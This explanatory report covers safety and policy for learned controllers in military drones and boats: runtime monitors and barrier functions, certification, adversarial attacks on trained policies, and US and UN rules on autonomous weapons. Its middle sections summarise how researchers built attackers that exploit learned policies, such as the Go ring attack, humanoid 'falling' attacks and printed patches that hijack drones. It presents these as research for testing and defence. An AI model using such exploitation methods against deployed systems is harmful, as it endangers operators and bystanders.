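If the floor is at 1,000 metres, the monitor must therefore act at 1,600 metres or above. The margin grows with speed, from 175 metres at 100 metres a second to 2,200 metres at 400 metres a second.

This calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that the jet has its full upward acceleration as soon as the half-second ends. If the acceleration builds up gradually, with a time constant of 0.4 seconds, the jet needs about 77 more metres. A jet that is upside down has to roll upright before it can pull up, and it loses about 200 metres during a one-second roll. In a steep dive, lift points partly sideways instead of up. The calculation also assumes flat ground, no downdraught and an accurate altimeter. Engineers add a margin for all of this, but the network can't use the height within that margin, which may matter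 in a fight.

### Control barrier functions

The switch to a backup is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. In every safe state, the vehicle must also have some available command for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive constant. While there is plenty of room, *h* may shrink quickly, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter passes on the network's command if it satisfies this condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

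For the altitude floor, *h* can be the height above the floor in metres. If we treat the descent rate as the command and ignore the half-second delay, then with *α* = 0.2 per second the jet may descend at up to 200 metres a second when it is 1,000 metres above the floor, 100 at 500 metres and 20 at 100 metres. Following that limit from 1,000 metres takes an upward acceleration of 0.2 × 200, or 40 metres per second squared, at the start and less later on, and 40 is the most this jet can produce. With *α* = 0.3, following the limit at 200 metres a second would take 60 metres per second squared, which the jet can't produce, so the guarantee would fail. With *α* = 0.2, a jet descending at 200 metres a second has to start slowing 1,000 metres above the floor, while the hard pull-up needs only 500 metres plus the distance covered during the delay.

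### The X-62A's guardrails

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, as far as its team knows. Software on the X-62A repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment. The manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. From the smallest margin along the predicted path, the software calculated a number *λ* between 0 and 1, and then blended the commands:

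command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

For example, if a pilot in a dive commands 0.5 g, the backup commands 2 g and *λ* is 0.6, the aircraft gets 1.4 g. When the aircraft is far from any limit, *λ* is practically zero and the pilot doesn't notice the system.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests and in many of them deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a boundary on the map. In one 10-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several of them. The aircraft stayed inside the altitude limits and the boundary every time.

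The team counts all 14 tests as successes, although the load sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. This happened because the simplified model treats the aircraft as a point with no wind acting on it and a very simple delay between command and response, while the real response is more complicated and overshoots. When the pilot kept pushing down at the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth. The team could have stopped the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

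These are good results, particularly because the pilot was trying to make the system fail. They come from the people who built it, one of whom runs a company that develops such filters. The tests did not include a learned controller or the risk of hitting another aircraft, which the team lists as future work.

### The system that saves F-16 pilots

The best evidence for automatic overrides comes from a system that monitors human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts an F-16's path over the terrain and, if the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

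AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, which may be a later count. One of the pilots saved was a foreign student who passed out under high g during training in Arizona.

The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% is the developer's estimate, and a list of saves doesn't show how often the system failed to act or pulled up when it didn't need to.

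Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor for a combat drone would. The ground doesn't move, its shape is known in advance, and pulling up is almost always the right response. The system also rarely has to act, because pilots seldom fly at the ground on purpose, whereas a network in training may head for it thousands of times.

### Training with a monitor

Designers therefore have to decide whether to use the monitor during training or only afterwards. Using it during training prevents crashes, which matters a great deal if the network trains on real hardware. But the network may then never learn to avoid crashes itself. If the monitor always pulls the jet out of a dive and the reward includes no penalty for this, training does not discourage diving at the altitude floor. Designers usually address this by deducting points each time the monitor steps in.

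*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested agents with and without a monitor on three standard control tasks, in which the agent chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers removed the monitor's override and its penalty, one measure of how far a quadcopter strayed from its target tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it roughly doubled. The agents also had to issue commands more often. The researchers removed both at once, so the study doesn't show how much the override and the penalty each contributed.

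In another version of the experiment, the agent controlled a pendulum but couldn't choose its own timing. The monitor overrode it on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like a hand-designed controller. Such a system might be safe, but we could learn almost nothing about the network from its success. Published results for a supervised controller should therefore include how often the monitor stepped in.

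The comparison without the monitor used the best saved version of each policy. Because training results vary a lot by chance, this can make a method look better than it is. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) took a stricter approach. It trained 880 agents, with and without monitors, and averaged the results for each set-up over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting points.

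### Where the guarantee ends

A monitor can act too late if its information is wrong. If the altimeter in the earlier example reads 100 metres too high, the jet will go 100 metres below the floor. If the jet is heavier than the monitor's model assumes and can manage only 30 metres per second squared instead of 40, it needs 767 metres and will go 167 metres below. A wrong weight and balance calculation brought down the YFQ-42A, and a monitor that took its figures from the same source would have repeated the error. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors and data wherever possible, but duplicate sensors help little if one false signal can distort the readings of both.

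Limits can also conflict. The X-62A's software combined its limits by always using the smallest margin, and its level turn respected the floor, the ceiling and the boundary all at once. But if another aircraft is directly above a diving jet, the pull-up that respects the floor may cause a collision. Similarly, a boat that turns to starboard for traffic may run into shallow water. The guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts from a state in which one backup can satisfy every limit. Otherwise someone has to decide beforehand which limit to break, and that decision depends on which losses are acceptable, which can't be settled by proof.

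In combat, the backup may be dangerous. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second and banked at 60 degrees needs about 46 seconds for a level 180-degree turn, and a steady turn is easy to predict and shoot at. Stopping is a reasonable backup for a harbour boat but a bad one for an attack boat under fire. It may be right for a drone to drop below its minimum safe altitude to dodge a missile, but the monitor would prevent it. Commanders could allow a lower minimum in wartime, but engineers would have to prove again that the backup works at the new limit.

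An opponent who knows the limits can exploit them. If a drone always levels off at the same height, an enemy fighter can follow it down and wait for it there. Varying the height would make the drone less predictable, but it could only level off higher, because physics sets the lowest safe height.

The most serious limitation is that somebody has to write down what "safe" means. This is easy for an altitude floor, which is a single number that a program can check a hundred times a second. Limits on speed, load, location and the time at which permission to attack expires are also easy to write down and check. There is no such formula for choosing the right target, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are an enemy truck and which are an ambulance. If somebody could, there would be no need for a trained network. A verifier can prove that a small change to a picture doesn't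 change the network's answer, but the answer may be wrong for both versions. A monitor can stop a drone from firing outside its permitted area, but not from firing at the wrong vehicle inside it.

### What civil regulators will accept

Civil aviation has the strictest rules for software, and they don't fit neural networks well. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives two reasons. The existing standards expect engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a network to one. The standards also measure how much of a program the tests have exercised, but every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

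Regulators sort software into levels according to the harm a failure could do, with A the most critical. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept networks only below the top two levels, A and B. It also accepts only offline supervised learning, so the network must stay fixed once it is in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual cases. An early case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It is rated level D because a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion.

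A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (G-34/WG-114) is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983 or ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only fixed networks trained by supervised learning, up to level C. The committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

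Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, which thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on what the finished network does. The FAA wants evidence such as the network's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The ACAS Xu case supports the FAA, because a verifier found a fault in the finished networks despite their careful development.

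The standard's first edition does not cover reinforcement learning, which produced the dogfighting agents. A June 2026 draft of EASA's guidance adds it, along with level 3 systems, which operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA (2026) divides aviation AI into four levels by the role of the human, of which level 3 is the highest. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August. The guidance is not law, but EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

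Monitors could eventually offer a way around some of these limits. EASA is looking at formal verification and runtime monitors as ways for applicants to meet its requirements. For now, the agency doesn't lower a network's level just because the network is part of a larger system.

None of this binds armed forces, which approve their own aircraft. But their methods for approving these controllers are no more settled than the civil regulators', and the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI also leaves out reinforcement learning. The civil committee's study of what its standard would need for reinforcement learning is still a draft, and EUROCAE aims to publish it by 30 June 2027. The US Air Force plans to choose the main supplier of mission software for its CCAs at about the same time.

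## What can an enemy do to a learned controller?

A monitor can keep a drone above a minimum altitude, but an enemy can still look for a manoeuvre that the drone's policy handles badly. A high average win rate gives little protection, because an enemy who finds one such manoeuvre can repeat it in every fight.

Researchers call this kind of weakness exploitability. In a contest that would be even under perfect play, it is the best possible opponent's win rate minus 50%. Nobody can calculate it for a complicated contest, because there are too many possible opponents. But anyone with access to a finished policy can estimate a minimum by training an attacker against it. If the attacker wins 90% of the time, the exploitability is at least 40 percentage points. A failed attack doesn't show that the policy is safe, because a better attacker might succeed.

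### Winning by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test on simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An earlier team had trained both by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and the blocker won 47% of games.

Gleave's team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The blocker could play against the runner as often as it needed, but had no access to the runner's network weights. It won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

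Odd behaviour alone didn't cause this, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The team then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner lost 78% of games to the normal blocker, more than before, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner observed.

The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, in which an agent that falls over loses immediately. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of fights while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of fights against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. A fighter pilot faces a similar constraint, because a manoeuvre that confuses the enemy is useless if it crashes the pilot's own aircraft.

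Retraining the runner against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But a runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to beat the normal blocker. New attackers trained against the retrained runners also won at least as often as the original attacker had, this time by tripping them.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The humanoid robots weren't especially good at their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a much stronger policy had the same weakness, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves, and a search then examines how the game might continue. The team could run the network on any position but did not use its weights.

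The researchers' first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train the Go program KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing to KataGo, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The team then trained another attacker against the defended program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman search setting, yet it lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against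 a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version running with more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. For one, they trained an attacker and then retrained the program against it, over nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type made it judge the board too locally.

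| Program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
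| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little effort, but an attacker who adapts can usually find a variation that works. Most of the successful variations were still rings, which a human can easily learn to defend against. Since changing the network didn't help, they suspect the weakness comes from self-play training, which the dogfighting agents also used.

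### Robustness research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work replaces simple self-play with a varied population of opponents. *FightLadder* (2024) tested this in the video game Street Fighter by training new attackers against finished policies. Policies from population methods were harder to exploit, but human players could still beat the tested policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats these results and still calls the problem an open challenge. One difficulty, according to *DiffFP* (2025), is that developers with limited computing power have to stop training each opponent early, so the population fills with half-trained ones.

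Finding weaknesses is getting easier, which helps both attackers and defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches directly for situations a policy handles badly, without first training another model to attack it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against attacks "a standard but flawed defense", though it also reports that developers have made their safeguards much harder to get past. The paper mostly covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about vehicle controllers, but the pattern is the same as in Go.

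### The same test in a chase

No published study appears to have trained an attacker against an air-combat policy like those on the X-62A. The closest test, in *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), is a simulated chase on a flat map in which three learned pursuers cooperate to catch two faster prey. The team froze the pursuers' policy and trained the prey against it. The prey could play against the pursuers repeatedly but had no access to their networks. In one version, each pursuer was invisible to the prey a quarter of the time.

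In that version, the pursuers caught prey that followed a simple script in 90% of runs, prey trained by self-play in 92%, and the attacking prey in only 58%. Training the attacking prey took about 2.4% as long as training the pursuers. The attacking prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed. This looks more like good evasion than a bizarre trick, but self-play had not produced it.

The attack did not work on pursuers that followed hand-written rules. They caught the attacking prey in 31% of runs and the scripted prey in 26%. But even under attack, the learned policy caught its prey nearly twice as often as these pursuers did, so an exploitable policy can still be the better choice.

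Five rounds of retraining the pursuers did not defeat the attack. Ma and colleagues also tried switching among several policies, but this made almost no difference if the attacker had trained against all of them. If it had trained against only a third of them, the effect of switching ranged from a 43% reduction in the attack's effectiveness to a 10% increase.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) tests a finished policy by training a new attacker against it. Experiments with real drones have used easier tests. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) reports 42 flights with two 10-centimetre drones against learned, conventional and human-controlled opponents. Policies trained against a population of opponents dealt better with varied opponents than policies trained only against the latest one. *AgilePE* (2026) reports pursuit and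 evasion that withstood sensor noise and aerodynamic disturbances.

### Four routes for an attack

**False or missing navigation signals** mislead hand-written controllers as well as learned ones, since both steer by the position they receive. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) simulates false satellite signals against a learned policy that keeps a drone away from other aircraft. Its defence is to train the policy together with an adversary that gains whenever the drone loses, which prepares the drone only for disturbances the adversary can produce. A vehicle can also check its satellite position against an independent estimate. This works best if the estimate is accurate, so under water a Doppler log is far more useful for the check than an inertial unit alone.

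An enemy can deceive a learned controller's perception by using decoys or changing an object's appearance. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a real flight experiment in which a drone carrying printed patterns drew away another drone, whose neural network was supposed to follow a person. The second drone was on average 0.47 metres from the path the attackers wanted, but that path swung only half a metre to either side, so the attack distracted the drone more than it precisely controlled it. When a person was also in view, the network sometimes responded to them instead. Combining different kinds of sensor is a sensible defence, because a pattern that fools a camera won't usually fool a radar.

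**Behaviour outside the training range.** An opponent may fly in a way the policy never met in training. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) trained a simulated dogfighting agent against one scripted opponent and tested it against eight variations from 400 starting positions. The agent did well overall, but its performance fell sharply in some conditions. The biggest factor was whether the opponent had a rule against flying too low, because the agent had learned to exploit that rule. The usual defence is more varied training. In *Satellite Chasers* (2024), a simulated satellite retrained against several different pursuers coped better with expert pursuers it had never met.

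**Captured vehicles.** Iran recovered an American Dive-LD undersea vehicle in September 2026, although nobody has shown that it extracted any useful software. With a working copy of a policy, an enemy can train an attacker in private, as the Go researchers did. Encrypting the software or erasing it after a loss makes this harder. But *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) argues that an enemy may not need a captured vehicle, because it could train an imitation of the policy on the positions and speeds that aircraft broadcast unencrypted. Military aircraft can switch off those broadcasts, though an enemy's radar can still record their movements. As a defence, the paper proposes switching between policies during flight. In simulation, this earned more reward than training against attacks. Training against attacks reduced collisions more consistently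 but made the drone's routes less efficient.

### One weakness, a hundred aircraft

Ma and colleagues point out that an attack on one manufacturer's policy threatens every customer who uses it. Likewise, if an air force runs one policy on its whole fleet, an attack on that policy threatens every aircraft.

Suppose 100 drones fly a mission that fails if 20 or more of them fail, and each drone has a 5% chance of failing. On average, five drones fail. If the failures are independent, as with worn bearings, the chance of 20 or more failing is about one in 10 million.

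Now suppose the 5% is the chance that the enemy has found a weakness in the policy all the drones share. The average number of failures is still five, but either all the drones fail or none do. The mission fails one time in 20, nearly 500,000 times as often as when the drones fail independently. Even if shared weaknesses account for only a tenth of the risk, the mission fails about one time in 200.

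If two policies had independent weaknesses, running each on half the fleet would cut the chance of losing all 100 drones from 5% to 0.25%, although the chance of losing exactly half would be 9.5%. The Air Force's common software interface for its CCAs would make such a mix possible. But different developers' policies may share weaknesses. Go players have used the ring attack against several programs besides KataGo, and Wang's attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against one of them and 3.5% against another.

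### Could patches keep up?

Enemies deceive human pilots too, and pilots with the same training may fall for the same trick. One software repair can also reach every aircraft, whereas an air force has to retrain its pilots one by one. But people can learn to avoid a trick from a short explanation. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack that way, while KataGo still lost to variations of it after extensive training.

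Whether patching is enough depends on two times. Let *P* be the time from an enemy's first use of a weakness until every aircraft has a tested repair, and *S* the time the enemy then needs to find another weakness. If the enemy uses each weakness as soon as it finds it, the fleet is exposed for this share of the time:

*P* / (*P* + *S*)

To keep the share below 5%, the time the enemy needs to find the next weakness (*S*) must be at least 19 times the repair time (*P*). A one-week repair is fast enough only if the enemy needs more than four months. If the enemy needs only a day, the repair must reach the whole fleet within about 76 minutes.

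Secrecy can make *S* much longer. Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker in about eight hours on four processor cores, but only because they had the policy and a simulator to run it in. The training took 20 million steps, which at the AlphaDogfight Trials' rate of 50 steps a second would equal more than 1,300 five-minute dogfights. No enemy could fight that many real ones to train an attacker. Without a copy of the policy, an enemy would have to build an imitation, adapt an attack on similar software or find a weakness by luck. The defender would therefore have to keep secret the policy itself, any accurate simulator of it and enough of its recorded behaviour to prevent a good imitation, even if the enemy captured a vehicle.

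*P* is hard to shorten safely. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, and Ma and colleagues expect months or even years between updates to commercial robots. An overnight repair, like the one Shield AI expects for CCAs, would have to rely mostly on simulated tests. The developers also need to know why aircraft are being lost, but a drone that doesn't return may leave no data.

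Each repair should also cover more than the attack that prompted it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a simple model in which *k* of *N* possible attacks still work, so a defender who tests attacks at random needs an average of *N*/*k* tests to find the next one. If 10 of 1,000 possible attacks work, the defender needs an average of about 100 tests to find the first, 1,000 to find the last, and 2,900 to find all ten. If one repair blocks a family of related attacks, the defender needs to find only one attack in that family. In Go, however, retraining programs against some ring attacks did not protect them against others.

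An enemy who finds a weakness in peacetime can save it for the first day of a war, when it may affect hundreds of aircraft before anyone starts work on a patch. Even a fast repair would come too late for that first attack, so the defender has to prepare beforehand, for example by running different policies across the fleet or by keeping some aircraft under human control.

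## Who decides to fire, and can a person stop a mistake?

An armed force that doesn't fully trust a learned controller can let it steer while a person controls the weapons. This protects against mistakes only if the person has enough time and information to notice them. The written rules guarantee less time and information than people often assume.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US white paper that calls the word flexible because the right level of judgment differs by weapon, by kind of warfare and by function within a single weapon.

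A commander who understands an autonomous weapon and decides when, where and why to use it can satisfy the directive's requirement for judgment without controlling the weapon manually or approving each shot. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear how much judgment is enough. The flexible wording lets one policy cover both a ship's missile defences and a patrol drone, but also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon doesn't comply.

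The testing duties are more concrete. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and it must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. After the first operational tests, any change to the software requires new tests to confirm that its safety features still work.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research under secretary at the first and the acquisition under secretary at the second. They check that the design accounts for risks to bystanders, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.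 A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures requires another review. A retrained combat policy might be such a change, but the directive gives no measure of "substantial". If a policy updated overnight did need another review, the officials would be unlikely to complete it by morning.

### Exemptions

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. They may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla. A general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group, so a weapon sent to sink any missile boat it finds would be autonomous.

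Just Security describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search could cover more than 500 square kilometres, an area that could contain many other vehicles.

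Supervised defensive weapons are exempt too, if they fire only at materiel (equipment, not people). For bases and crewed ships, this exemption covers only defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels has no such limit. As written, the directive therefore gives weapons that defend uncrewed vessels more freedom than weapons that defend crewed ships. The directive does not apply to mines.

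The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. It inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the update to the directive for keeping the waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of any waiver, report changes to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

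### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose wording is known.

The targeting doctrine revised in April shows policy moving toward more autonomy. It describes AI initiating actions while humans monitor and, according to NDTV, states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

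In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to count delay as a risk when deciding whether to use counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

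The office that promotes responsible use of AI has not grown to match. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports the Government Accountability Office's finding that three of the oversight office's ten posts were filled by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with that plan.

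### What the law of war requires

Three legal duties apply to every attack, whatever steers the weapon. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call it off if it turns out to be unlawful.

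Software can help with distinction when the target has a recognisable signature, such as a warship's radar. Proportionality is much harder to automate. If an enemy missile boat lies beside a ferry, sinking the boat might be lawful when it is about to fire on a troopship but unlawful when it is a wreck under tow. A camera might show nearly the same picture in both cases, because they differ in what sinking the boat would achieve.

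Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of new weapons, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement.

A lawyer can't judge whether a weapon will distinguish targets without knowing how often it fails to, so weak test evidence weakens the legal review. Hegseth's memo asks lawyers to finish counter-drone reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. That may be enough time for a gun that shoots at small drones, but for a weapon with a learned controller, producing the information would take longer than reviewing it.

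### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether they should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The convention's review conference, which ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament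 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

About 100 states had asked for binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Russia actively prolonged the talks. It lists Ukraine among the states that supported or could accept a binding protocol, even though Ukraine depends heavily on attack drones.

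In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, but the Geneva talks require consensus, so that majority can't overrule an objection there. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a separate process without the consensus rule. Supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans started such processes, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

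Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that rules must be set before armed forces build their practices around these weapons. The US government replies that automated identification could let weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less harm to civilians. That is possible, but it can't be checked for the vehicles described in earlier sections because nobody has published their identification error rates.

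The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Armed boats and jets mostly attack vehicles and structures, so they would probably fall under the restrictions. A boat or jet could still be banned if a learned controller made it unpredictable, but states would first have to agree on how to measure unpredictability.

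### A CCA told to defend an area

In the version the Air Force describes, the drone finds an intruder and reports it, and a person decides whether to fire. When the target is beyond visual range, that person sees a symbol on a display, with a speed, an altitude and perhaps an identity. Software works these out from sensor readings, so if it mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the display will show a bomber.

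Suppose the drone reports an intruder 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, and has to fire before the intruder comes within 30 kilometres. The person then has two minutes to decide whether to allow the shot. With eight intruders at once, that falls to 15 seconds each.

The delay between approval and firing also matters. If the drone fires 30 seconds after the person approves, the target has moved 7.5 kilometres and another aircraft may have crossed its path. A careful design would cancel the approval if the drone loses track of the target or can no longer tell it from another aircraft nearby.

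If a person orders a drone to shoot down anything in an area that fails an identification check, the drone chooses the targets, so it becomes an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. It would probably be exempt if it only intercepted missiles aimed at a crewed fighter while an operator supervised, because the exemption for defending crewed platforms includes defence by other vehicles on the network.

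### An attack boat that loses its link

If an operator selects a warship on the screen and the link to the attacking boat fails 2 kilometres from the target, the boat needs another 111 seconds to reach it at 35 knots. The boat remains semi-autonomous under the US definition if it continues towards only that ship, like a missile that homes on a target its crew selected.

A ship doing 10 knots travels about 570 metres in that time. If two ships were 500 metres apart at the start, one may now be where the other was, so a boat that steers for the target's last known position could hit the wrong ship. A boat that follows the target's image is more likely to hit the right one, but if smoke hides the target, the tracker may lock on to a neighbouring ship.

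If the boat loses the warship and searches for a replacement, it selects a target by itself.

Nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone, even if a ferry appears. The operator therefore has to check for civilian traffic before the boat reaches the area where jamming is likely, and set a time after which it must turn away or disable its warhead. The same is true of many missiles, but a boat may spend much longer out of contact.

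### An armed vessel and an unidentified craft

Suppose an unidentified boat heads for an armed uncrewed vessel at 30 knots. If the vessel's camera detects the boat at 3 kilometres, an operator has about three and a quarter minutes to hail it by radio, use lights and sirens, turn the vessel away and decide whether to fire warning shots. The boat could be carrying explosives, or its crew could be curious fishermen with their radio off.

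The operator of an uncrewed vessel can wait longer for evidence of an attack than the crew of a warship can, because waiting too long endangers a machine rather than a crew. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels doesn't reflect this difference. It requires supervision, so a vessel that kept selecting targets after losing contact with its operator would no longer fit the exemption. It also covers only materiel targets, and the directive doesn't explain how that applies to a boat with people aboard. If the link is lost, the safer design is to lock the weapon and have the vessel withdraw.

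| Case | What the person decides | When | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, person approves each shot | Whether to attack this aircraft | Up to about two minutes before firing | A track that software has built |
| CCA, standing order | Area, time limit and identification check | Before the intruders appear | Intelligence and a forecast of traffic |
| Attack boat without a link | Which ship to attack, and when to give up | Before the link fails | Video that soon goes out of date |
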